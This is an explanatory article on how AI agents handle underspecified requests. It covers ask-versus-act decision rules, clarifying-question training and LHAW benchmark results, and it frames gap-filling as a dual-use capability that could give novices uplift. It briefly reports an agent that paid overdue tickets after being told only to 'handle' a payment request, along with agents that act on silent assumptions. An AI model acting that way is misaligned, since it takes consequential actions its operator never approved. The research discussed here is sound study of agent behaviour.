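# Underspecified requests and AI agents: gap-filling as a dual-use capability

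## What is an underspecified request, and what can an agent do with one?

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to decide what to do. A manager who types "Organise a team offsite", for example, has not mentioned the purpose of the trip, who counts as the team, when people are free, the budget, or whether "organise" means drawing up a proposal or paying for a hotel. A human assistant would decide some of these points alone and ask about the rest. People now give such requests to AI agents, and much of an agent's usefulness depends on how it handles the missing details. The same skill could help someone who wants to do harm but could not plan it alone.

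An agent here means a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) with access to tools that act on the world, such as an email account, a file system or a payment service. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop. The model receives the request and any available context, selects a tool, fills in its settings and gets the result back. It may then call another tool, ask the person a question or give a final answer. Unlike a chatbot's error, an agent's error may take effect, as a sent email or a payment, before anyone has read it.

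The operator is the person who gives the agent its goal, though most papers say "user". Intent inference means using the request and its context to work out what the operator wants, such as concluding that the manager wants a day of planning rather than a party. Gap-filling means supplying the missing details, steps and choices so that the agent can carry out the request, such as finding a venue with a meeting room and working back from the date to a booking deadline. An agent can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it might plan a weekend without mistakes for a team that wanted only an afternoon.

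People leave things out for several reasons. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) cites the argument from linguistics that underspecification is a desirable feature of language because it keeps utterances short. In *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add that users may lack the time or domain knowledge to spell out a task. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) note in *QuestBench* that users may also not know what the model lacks or what the task requires. A manager who omits the budget could state it if asked, but someone who has never run an event cannot mention the venue's cancellation terms if it hasn't occurred to them that there are any.

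### Ambiguity and missing information

Researchers disagree about where ambiguity stops and underspecification begins. On the narrow view, an ambiguous request has several possible meanings, while an underspecified one has a clear aim but lacks a fact needed to reach it. For example, the manager's request is ambiguous if the company uses "offsite" for both a half-day meeting and a weekend away, but underspecified if everybody knows "offsite" means the weekend and nobody has named a budget.

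QuestBench makes the narrow view precise. Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified exactly when its constraints and known values don't determine the target. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and we want to know how many she has now. Let x₀ be the number of eggs she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number she has left. The problem gives one constraint, y = x₀ − x₁, and one value, x₁ = 1, which aren't enough to compute y. Li and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. Here x₀ alone is sufficient, so one question is enough. Ambiguity arises earlier, when someone translates the problem into equations. An ambiguous sentence can be translated into several different sets of equations, each of which may be solvable.

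Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend the definition to problems that need several missing facts, and measure how underspecified a problem is by the number needed, k. Suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Questions must cover three traits (gills, eggs, feathers) to be sure of identifying it, so k is 3, although a "yes" to gills identifies the shark at once. They also draw a practical distinction between ambiguous requests, whose wording contains the competing readings, and requests with a missing fact, whose wording gives no sign of it.

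Unlike a puzzle, an errand can be completed with information missing, which the formal definition does not capture. Nobody can answer the egg question without x₀, but an agent that hasn't been told the budget can still book a hotel. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that fits errands better, in which underspecification is the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In the paper's example, a developer's instructions for an automated trip adviser cover tone and subject but not visa rules or weather warnings, so one model may give a traveller a weather warning and another may not.

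Other papers treat ambiguity as a form of underspecification. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues divide underspecification into ambiguity and "missingness". One task is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary instead, and the version with missing information names the file but not the output to produce. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) likewise counts questions containing words with two meanings or unclear references as a type of underspecified question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) instead groups earlier work by cause, separating incomplete task descriptions from the AI system's failures to understand what the user wanted.

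For agents, the most useful account is that of She and colleagues, who treat ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. "Organise a team offsite" may give nearly enough information to an agent that can open last year's plan and this year's budget, but far too little to one that cannot. Giving the agent more to read can therefore close a gap, as can rewording the request.

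### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by removing information from complete tasks, sorts the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. With a goal gap, the end product is unclear. Someone asked to "write the summary" may not know who it is for or how long it should be. Constraints are the limits, rules and methods that apply while doing the task. A person who asks for "a reasonable flight" has a price in mind but has not stated it. With an input gap, it is unclear which source or file to use, as when a colleague asks for the latest version of a form and three folders each hold one. Context is the background that insiders take for granted. A new employee told to "send the report to the team" may not know which team, or whether to use email or chat.

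The boundaries between these are not sharp. AM-Bench uses three groups, counting inputs as context and expanding constraints to include permissions, such as which records an agent may open and whose approval it needs. Unlike most other gaps, an unstated permission doesn't prevent the agent from doing the work. The agent may organize an excellent offsite but break a spending rule that nobody mentioned.

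In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers spent two weeks putting questions from their own work to a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as the period or the population, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Three researchers are a very small sample, and literature search questions differ from errands, so the percentages are weak evidence of how managers brief an agent, though they do show that trained people regularly leave out technical terms.

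### Expert details and private details

Gaps of all four kinds can also be sorted by who could fill them. An expert detail is one that any competent practitioner could supply, such as a suitable method. A private detail is one that only the operator knows, such as which account to pay from, who should receive the invitation, or what the budget is. A professional event planner who has never met the manager knows to secure the venue before the catering, but doesn't know what the manager can spend.

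| What "organise a team offsite" leaves open | Kind of gap | Expert or private detail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the trip | Goal | Private |
| Whether to propose or to book | Goal | Private |
| Budget | Constraint | Private |
| Order of work and booking deadlines | Constraint | Expert |
| Where to look for suitable venues | Input | Expert |
| Dates when people are free | Input | Private, though a shared calendar may hold them |
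| Who belongs to "the team" | Context | Private, though a staff list may show it |
| Dietary and access needs | Context | Both: a planner knows to collect them, the team knows the answers |

An agent with access to the operator's files can look up some private details, such as those in the calendar and the staff list. Expert details come from the model's training or a search of public sources, and are available to any operator who asks.

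Wen and colleagues come close to this distinction when they argue that agents should separate uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can give. In two of their examples, the researchers removed a detail from a question and scored the new answer against a checklist written for the original. One question was about how a drug works in moderate-to-severe eczema. With the severity removed, the answer still discussed moderate and severe disease, and its score stayed at 1.0. The other question named a species of fungus. When the rewritten version said only "a fungus", the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The severity can be read as an expert detail, which a specialist in skin disease could have restored, and the species as a private detail, which only the user could supply, although this inference goes beyond the paper.

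### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent has five main options, and may use several of them in one job. It can ask the operator a clarifying question. It can look for the missing information in its environment, for example by opening the calendar or finding last year's invoice. It can make an assumption and say so ("I have planned for twelve people and one night"), or assume silently and book for twelve. It can also decline, because too much is missing or because it should not do the task.

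Whether an agent should ask about a missing detail or fill it in depends largely on the type of detail. If a private detail isn't in any file, the operator has to supply it. Asking about a detail that takes expertise to settle mostly wastes the operator's time, and an operator without the relevant training may be unable to answer. Stating an assumption works well if the operator reads it before the agent acts, for instance before it sends a payment. One group of researchers gives the example of an operator who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay, reject, notify the operator or ask, and it pays the overdue tickets. The researchers class this as a misaligned action because the operator never stated the assumption behind it, and they say the agent should have listed the pending requests and asked.

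Wen and colleagues measured how often research agents took some of these courses. They removed scope, terminology and preferences from queries all at once, then gave the queries to systems including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. Across three sets of questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs and stated an assumption in 8% to 33%. In the remaining 55% to 74%, it answered without indicating that anything was missing. Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller model trained for this kind of work, asked in 2% of runs or fewer. The agents had no instructions warning them that queries might be incomplete, and a wrong guess in a literature report does less harm than a wrong hotel booking, so agents in other settings may well ask more often.

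Silent assumptions are hard to detect from results because many turn out to be right. In a study of information seeking, Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model only the opening information from medical cases and told it to choose an answer without asking questions. It chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that an agent had the facts it needed or looked for them.

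### Dual use, and two questions

The tasks described so far are harmless, but gap-filling appears to be dual-use, meaning that it serves harmless and harmful ends alike, since choosing a method, ordering the steps and finding what they require is the same kind of work whatever the aim. This could matter most for novices, meaning operators without training in the task's field. A surgeon, for example, is a novice at tax law. Some evaluators also apply the term to tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades cyber tests from novice to expert.

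Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they had before. A system that only repeats what a web search would have found provides very little uplift. Execution uplift is the part that comes from the agent doing the work rather than explaining how to do it. For example, someone who cannot program may still be unable to make a website after a chatbot clearly explains web design, but an agent can build the site for them.

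Concern about novices is already common in writing on AI risk. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes "profound dual-use implications" of interfaces that give people without specialist expertise access to advanced capabilities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the expert report, mentions underground marketplaces that sell packaged AI tools, which reduces the skill needed for cyberattacks. Neither observation is specifically about gap-filling. The maker of a packaged tool has already built in some of the expertise, whereas a general agent given a novice's one-line goal would have to supply it itself.

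How much an agent must fill in depends on the specification level, which is how much of the plan the instruction already contains. This ranges from a one-sentence goal to an expert's full plan. An agent that succeeds with the full plan may fail with only the goal, and a test that uses just one of them won't reveal the difference. Should developers and evaluators measure the ability to work from a bare goal as a risk in its own right? And can anyone restrain that ability for harmful tasks without also removing it for ordinary ones, such as planning a manager's offsite?

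## How does an agent get from a vague goal to a concrete plan?

An agent that receives a vague goal has to work out what the operator probably wants, divide the job into steps it can carry out, and settle the choices the request left open. It then acts, reads the result, and changes the plan if necessary. A language model does all of this by producing text and tool calls, so these stages are less separate in practice than this description suggests, and a model may skip one.

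### One report, step by step

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Suppose that in mid-October a sales manager tells an agent, "Put together the quarterly sales report for Thursday's meeting." The agent can open her email, calendar and the shared drive.

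The agent first forms hypotheses about the goal. "Quarterly" might mean the last calendar quarter (July to September) or the last full quarter of the company's financial year (June to August). The manager may want a document to hand out or slides to show. The agent doesn't have to settle these points yet, but it will plan better if it has noticed them.

The agent then breaks the job into subtasks. It has to find the sales figures, pick out the right months, total them by region, compare them with an earlier period, write up the result and save it where people at the meeting can open it. She and colleagues define a subtask as a unit of work specific enough for one tool call to address. By that definition, "find the sales figures" is still too big, so the agent splits it into searching the shared drive, opening a spreadsheet and reading the right sheet.

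Each sub-task contains open choices, and the agent can settle many of them with defaults it learned in training. For example, sales reports often compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, because sales rise and fall with the seasons. An agent trained on many such reports can make this comparison without being told to. It can settle other choices by checking earlier work. Last quarter's report in the shared folder runs to two pages and gives its figures in euros, so the agent uses the same length and currency. According to *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), missing information may already be in the conversation, be retrievable through tools, or be known only to the user. It makes sense to check these sources in that order, since only the last takes up the operator's time.

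The agent then acts and reads the result. The spreadsheet opens, but the September figures for the northern region are blank. According to an email in the manager's inbox, they will arrive on Wednesday. The agent revises its plan. It builds the rest of the report, leaves a marked space for the northern figures and adds a task to fill them in on Wednesday. If it had kept to its original plan, it might have wrongly reported that northern sales had collapsed.

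The agent still doesn't know which quarter to use. Of the ten earlier reports in the folder, seven cover calendar quarters and three cover fiscal quarters, and nothing in the files shows which kind Thursday's meeting needs. The manager has written one sentence, and the agent has taken the rest of the plan from its training or the files, including the parts that require some knowledge of sales analysis.

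### When to ask and when to act

The old reports suggest a probability of 0.7 that the manager wants the calendar quarter and 0.3 that she wants the fiscal one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for using these numbers. Let P(g | request, context) be the probability of goal g given the request and everything else the agent has read, and let U(a, g) be how much action a is worth if g is the true goal. The expected value of an action is its worth under each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal and added up:

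EV(a) = Σ P(g | request, context) × U(a, g)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected value. It asks the user a question first when the answer would, on average, raise that value by more than the interruption would lower it.

Suppose a right guess is worth 10 points and asking subtracts 1. The value of a wrong guess depends on what the agent does with the report. If the agent emails it straight to the board, using the wrong quarter is embarrassing and subtracts 20. If the agent saves a draft that the manager can quickly switch to the other quarter, a wrong guess is still worth 8.

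| | Wrong guess costs 20 | Wrong guess still worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier goal | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 |
| Ask, then act | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act |

The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, and only the stakes differ. When the report goes to the board, a wrong guess is 30 points worse than a right one, so the agent should act without asking only if the chance of error is below 1 in 30. With the draft, the difference is 2 points, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above one half, which can't happen when there are two possible goals and the agent picks the likelier one. Under a fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%", the agent would therefore interrupt the manager needlessly over the draft, but would email the board without checking if it was 95% sure.

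*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) makes this criticism of confidence thresholds and adapts the rule to language-model agents. The value of information is the expected value of the agent's best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give, minus the expected value of its best action now. For the report to the board, it is 10 − 1 = 9. For the draft, it is 10 − 9.4 = 0.6, which is too little to justify asking. A question such as who typed last quarter's report has no value, however unsure the agent is of the answer, because the answer would not change what the agent does.

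To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues prompt a model to assign a probability to each possible goal. The model then proposes questions, predicts how the user would answer under each goal, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and stops when no result is above zero. The questions have to be yes/no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small. The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game where a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for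 the best confidence threshold.

The researchers supplied the values in that game, but an office agent has to estimate both the probabilities and the stakes, such as how much harm a wrong report to the board would do. A bad estimate of either can lead to the wrong choice.

The downside of asking varies too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* adds an extra penalty for low-value questions. A language model scores each question's expected usefulness, v, and the extra penalty is 1 − v/10, so a question that scores 2 is penalized an extra 0.8 and one that scores 10 gets no extra penalty. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 underspecified software tasks, suggests that extra questions also have a downside for the agent, because they bring in irrelevant or unusable information that offsets whatever the agent learns from them.

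An agent can also gather evidence without interrupting anyone. Suppose it learns from the meeting invitation that Thursday's meeting is with the board. If all three fiscal-quarter reports in the folder went to the board, but only one of the seven calendar-quarter reports did, then three of the four board reports were fiscal. The probability of the fiscal quarter rises from 0.3 to 0.75, which makes it the agent's new best guess. The agent should still ask if a wrong guess loses 20, since acting on the new guess yields only 2.5 on average.

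### Where the rule and the skill came from

The rule long predates language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software may take the next step. LookOut used a text classifier, trained initially on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

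Horvitz treated asking as a third option alongside acting and doing nothing, with its own expected value, which produces two probability thresholds instead of one. Suppose that filling in an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, that doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8 in the same two cases, and that asking is worth 0.9 and 0.6. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants the appointment filled in is below about 29%, asking is best between about 29% and 86%, and acting is best above that. The thresholds vary with the situation. For instance, unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability before it acts.

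Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the goal is unclear. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Similarly, an agent preparing the sales report could finish the July and August figures, which both quarters include, before it settles the rest.

LookOut observed the user to detect one narrow goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person as a partner who can help the machine understand the goal. It describes a game, now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only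 on the current state of the world and the robot's current probabilities, so neither player has to track the full history.

In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely, and assumed the human was maximizing only the value of their own turn, would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. Giving up 0.04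 on the first turn therefore gains the human 3.2 on the second.

Assistance games explain why a machine would try to learn what somebody wants without a separate rule telling it to, since learning the goal is how it earns its reward. They also explain why the wording of a request is evidence of what the person wants. People choose their words so that others will understand them, so a manager who knows the agent can see the folder may leave out the quarter because she thinks the folder makes it obvious. The definition of an assistance game puts no limit on what the human may want, so a machine that plays the game well is equally useful to someone with harmful aims.

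But the best strategy in these games is hard to work out. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes solving them as previously intractable. Its example is a human and a robot preparing a meal when only the human knows the recipe. Work on these games continues, for instance in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). The language models in today's agents learned to fill gaps differently, by training on text and then on human preferences.

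*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page, which is different from doing what someone asks. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of a larger set of prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train the first model to produce outputs that the second would score highly.

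The researchers told the labelers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. In the instructions for the final evaluations, helpful behaviour included answering the question that someone meant to ask, even if they had asked it badly. The same instructions included a distinction similar to the one between expert and private details. When writing a polite reply to an email for a user, the model should not make up that the user is busy this week but free next weekend. It may invent the setting if the user asks for an email to Socrates.

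The labelers preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in the preference training. A model therefore doesn't seem to need training examples of every kind of request to work out what someone wants.

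Preference training taught less about when to ask. The researchers told labelers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed many of the cases in which a question would have been the best response. The labelers also had not written the prompts, so, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, they could misread what the user meant. A labeler who rewards a confident guess faces no consequences if it is wrong, unlike a manager who receives the wrong report. While producing the training data, the labelers also put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

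### Choosing questions by information gain

Some researchers now train models to ask clarifying questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a "clarifier", a 1.7-billion-parameter model that works alongside an agent and only asks questions. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, in which they made the customer's request vague. Whenever the agent used a tool, the clarifier read the result and either asked the simulated customer a question or stayed silent.

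Its reward during training was the information gain, meaning how far the customer's answer moved the model towards the true goal:

reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

Deng and colleagues average this over the words of the goal, so that long goals don't count for more. In the sales report example, an answer that settles the quarter raises the probability of the true goal to 1. With natural logarithms, the gain is 0.36 if the manager wanted the calendar quarter, which the agent gave a probability of 0.7, and 1.20 if she wanted the fiscal quarter, which it gave 0.3. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.61. Silence scores zero and a useless question scores zero or less, so the scoring favors silence when the clarifier has nothing useful to ask.

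For each point in a conversation, the researchers sampled several questions, had the simulated customer answer each one, and trained the clarifier to favor those that earned above-average reward. The customer revealed a detail only when the question was specific and relevant. If the customer had revealed details more freely, the clarifier could have earned its reward with vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?"

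Across five agent models, a trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task in the same role, and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the clarifier for questions that another language model judged to be good. The smallest agent then succeeded on only 8.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 14.3% with no questions, so questions that a judge rates highly don't necessarily help the agent.

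Questions could not have helped that agent much, because even with the customer's full request from the start, it completed only 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% from the vague version. Most of its failures therefore had some other cause. The clarifier brought its success rate to 17.8%, a gain of about four tasks out of 165. As the researchers raised the limit on questions, success climbed from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or declined. Training the method also requires knowing the true goal. A simulator can provide this, but a real operator has only the vague request and may give an incomplete answer.

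Information gain does not account for the stakes. In the sales report example, it is 0.61 both when the report goes to the board and when it stays a draft, although the answer is worth 9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A clarifier trained only on information gain would tend to ask in both cases. Deng and colleagues say that in practice an agent or a controller would have to weigh a question's benefit against the burden on the user.

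### Where language-model agents depart from the rule

Without such training, agents often make silent assumptions, as the research agents in Wen and colleagues' tests did. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a question about a financial table that lists both 2018 and 2019. The question doesn't name a year, and a standard model answers immediately, wrongly combining the two figures. They trained a model on example conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it never asked for clarification. It learned when to ask only after they added a reward for asking when a question was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear, alongside a reward for information gain. It then asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

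An agent can make unstated assumptions at several steps of the plan. She et al. distinguish choosing a tool that doesn't fit the task, filling in a setting that nothing in the context supports, and committing to one reading of a request that allows several. In the sales report, the third might be just a date filter set to July through September, which the manager would be unlikely to notice in a finished table.

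Agents also commit too early. Gulati and colleagues took incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' benchmark and supplied the missing details at different points in the run. In one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths, 0.39 at seven tenths and 0.40 if it never arrived. They reason that an agent can't recover work it has already built on a wrong assumption, so if 60% of its actions so far depended on the missing detail, an answer that would have been worth 9 at the start is now worth at most 3.6. A missing input, such as which file to use, did less damage, and learning it still helped somewhat up to about halfway through. Some of these results rest on only a few tasks.

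When left to decide for themselves, none of the models asked questions at the best time. Each model completed 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced these and may time their questions differently.

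An agent that followed the rule exactly would still choose badly if its probabilities were wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the calendar quarter when the evidence supports only 0.7, and a wrong guess has a value of -20. It calculates an expected value of 9.1 for acting, which is higher than the 9 it would get by asking, so it emails the board a report whose true expected value is 1.

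Measurements suggest that models are often poor judges of what they don't know. When Li, Wu and Meng simply prompted a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. A larger model might do better. *CLEAT* (2026), which introduces another method of training agents to clarify, reports that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in accuracy. Pu and colleagues found something similar among models without special training. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most from them overall, but on two of their three sets of tasks it gained the least per question.

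## How well do agents fill gaps, and which gaps stop them?

To measure gap-filling, researchers take a task that an agent can already do, remove part of the instruction and run the agent again. If it still succeeds, it has filled the gap itself. If it fails, they can let it question a simulated operator, and if it then succeeds, this shows that the missing information had stopped it. The most detailed results of this kind come from LHAW, which Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in February 2026.

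### How LHAW makes gaps

Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and combine tools, SWE-Bench Pro tests whether it can fix reported faults in real software, and TheAgentCompany tests it on office work in a simulated software firm. The team kept only tasks that agents could complete, or mostly complete, with the full instructions, so that a failure after information was removed would suggest the missing information was the cause rather than a lack of skill.

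A language model then split each instruction into short pieces of information and gave every piece two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability is how well the agent could recover the right value by itself. The two scores give a ranking:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One task asks for a payroll spreadsheet made from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The agent fails if it gives the finished spreadsheet the wrong name, so the name's criticality is 1. Nothing in the folder reveals it, so the name's guessability is 0 and its priority is 1. The name of the attendance file is just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5. A detail with an obvious default has a priority of 0, however critical it is.

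The model then rewrote each instruction to leave out one or two high-priority pieces. The released variants delete these pieces, but the researchers also tried replacing them with vague words such as "the file". On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the versions with deletions and 19.2% of the vaguely worded ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to guess confidently and wrongly, while deletions are easier to notice.

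Finally, they ran agents several times on each version and sorted the versions by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently.
- **Benign:** every attempt reached the same successful result, so the agent reliably filled the gap.

The researchers discarded versions in which the deletion produced a new, complete task. For example, removing the ages from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a request for all users, which an agent can carry out. Of 233 versions of 13 office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

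In the runs where agents could ask questions, another language model played the operator and answered only from the full instruction. The agents' own instructions included a warning that the task might lack critical information, so these agents were more alert to gaps than agents in ordinary use would be.

### What happened on MCP-Atlas

In the scores below, a variant counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The models date from late 2025 and now have successors.

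| Model | Full instructions | Gaps, cannot ask | Gaps, can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(Pu and colleagues' tables give two different values for Gemini 3 Pro when it can ask.)

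Opus 4.5 scores 100% with full instructions because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could all do. Its 47% score on the underspecified variants depends on the mix, which the researchers set at 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical variants, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones, so it would have scored 59% with equal numbers of each. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models and kinds of gap, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary vague request goes wrong.

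Asking questions helped most on the variants the agent rarely solved alone. It raised Opus 4.5's solve rate from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical variants, but only from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones. Asking also kept a second missing piece from lowering the solve rate. Without questions, Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the variants with one missing piece and 38.7% of those with two. When it could ask, it solved 73.7% and 80.6%, respectively.

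None of the agents fully recovered its score with full instructions, even though the simulated operator had every missing answer. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. Among failed attempts in which an agent had asked something, it flagged an average of 58% for asking about the wrong thing and 48% for asking too few questions. For most agents, failing to use a correct answer was less common. So agents often had trouble working out which information was missing, even after a warning that something might be.

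### Which kinds of information were missing

Pu and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of missing information. A variant missing two pieces counts once for each, so the 100 MCP-Atlas variants contain 162 gaps. The paper does not report the gap counts below, but they are the ones that fit its percentages and total.

| Missing information | Gaps on MCP-Atlas | Opus 4.5, cannot ask | Opus 4.5, can ask | Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, cannot ask |
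|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 52 | 42.3% | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| Constraint | 49 | 36.7% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Input | 49 | 40.8% | 83.7% | 91.3% |
| Context | 12 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Opus 4.5 solved 11 of the 12 cases with missing context, and being able to ask questions did not improve its score. The other four models solved between 9 and 11. These results suggest that agents supply domain knowledge far better than facts that only the operator holds. The difference is probably too large to be chance, even with so few cases. A 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 12 runs from roughly 65% to 99%, which is still above the other scores in that column.

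But the paper's types do not match the division between expert and private details. Context includes expert details, such as technical terms, conventions such as date formats, and knowledge of particular software, but also private ones, such as an organisation's rule for when overtime pay begins. Constraints include cut-offs and budgets that only the operator knows, but also the choice of method, which a practitioner could make. The 91.7% and 36.7% are therefore not scores for expert and private details respectively.

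LHAW's selection procedure makes expert details even scarcer. These details should be easy to guess, which gives them low priority for removal, so the procedure will tend to leave them in the instruction. This may be why so few context gaps reached the final set. Because LHAW concentrates on the gaps that are hardest to fill, its overall scores probably understate how well agents supply ordinary professional knowledge.

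The same type of gap can be easy to fill in one setting and nearly impossible in another, which may also explain some of the differences. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 did as well with missing inputs as with missing context. In a software project, an agent that doesn't know which file to change can search the code until it finds the fault. On MCP-Atlas, an agent that doesn't know which data source the operator meant may have nothing to search. Missing goals were still the hardest on SWE-Bench Pro for all four models tested, with scores between 57% and 64%.

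### Two ways to get a high score on code

The four models handled the gaps on SWE-Bench Pro differently. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the variants whether or not it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without asking and 91% when it could ask. With full instructions, Sonnet 4.5 had scored 96% and GPT-5.2 had scored 88%.

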